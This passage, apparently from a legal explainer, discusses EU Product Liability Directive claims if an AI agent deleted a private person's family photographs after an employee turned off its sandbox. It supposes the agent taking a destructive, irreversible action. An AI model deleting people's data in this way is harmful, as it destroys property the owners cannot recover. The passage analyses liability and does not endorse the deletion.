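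The result would also differ if the agent had deleted a private person's family photographs in the EU. Under the Product Liability Directive, the owner could claim from the developer without proving carelessness, provided the agent went on the market after December 9, 2026 and was defective. The developer couldn't rely on its $40,000 limit. It would argue that an employee turning off a working sandbox doesn't make the agent defective, and the court would have to decide whether the developer should have foreseen that people would turn it off.
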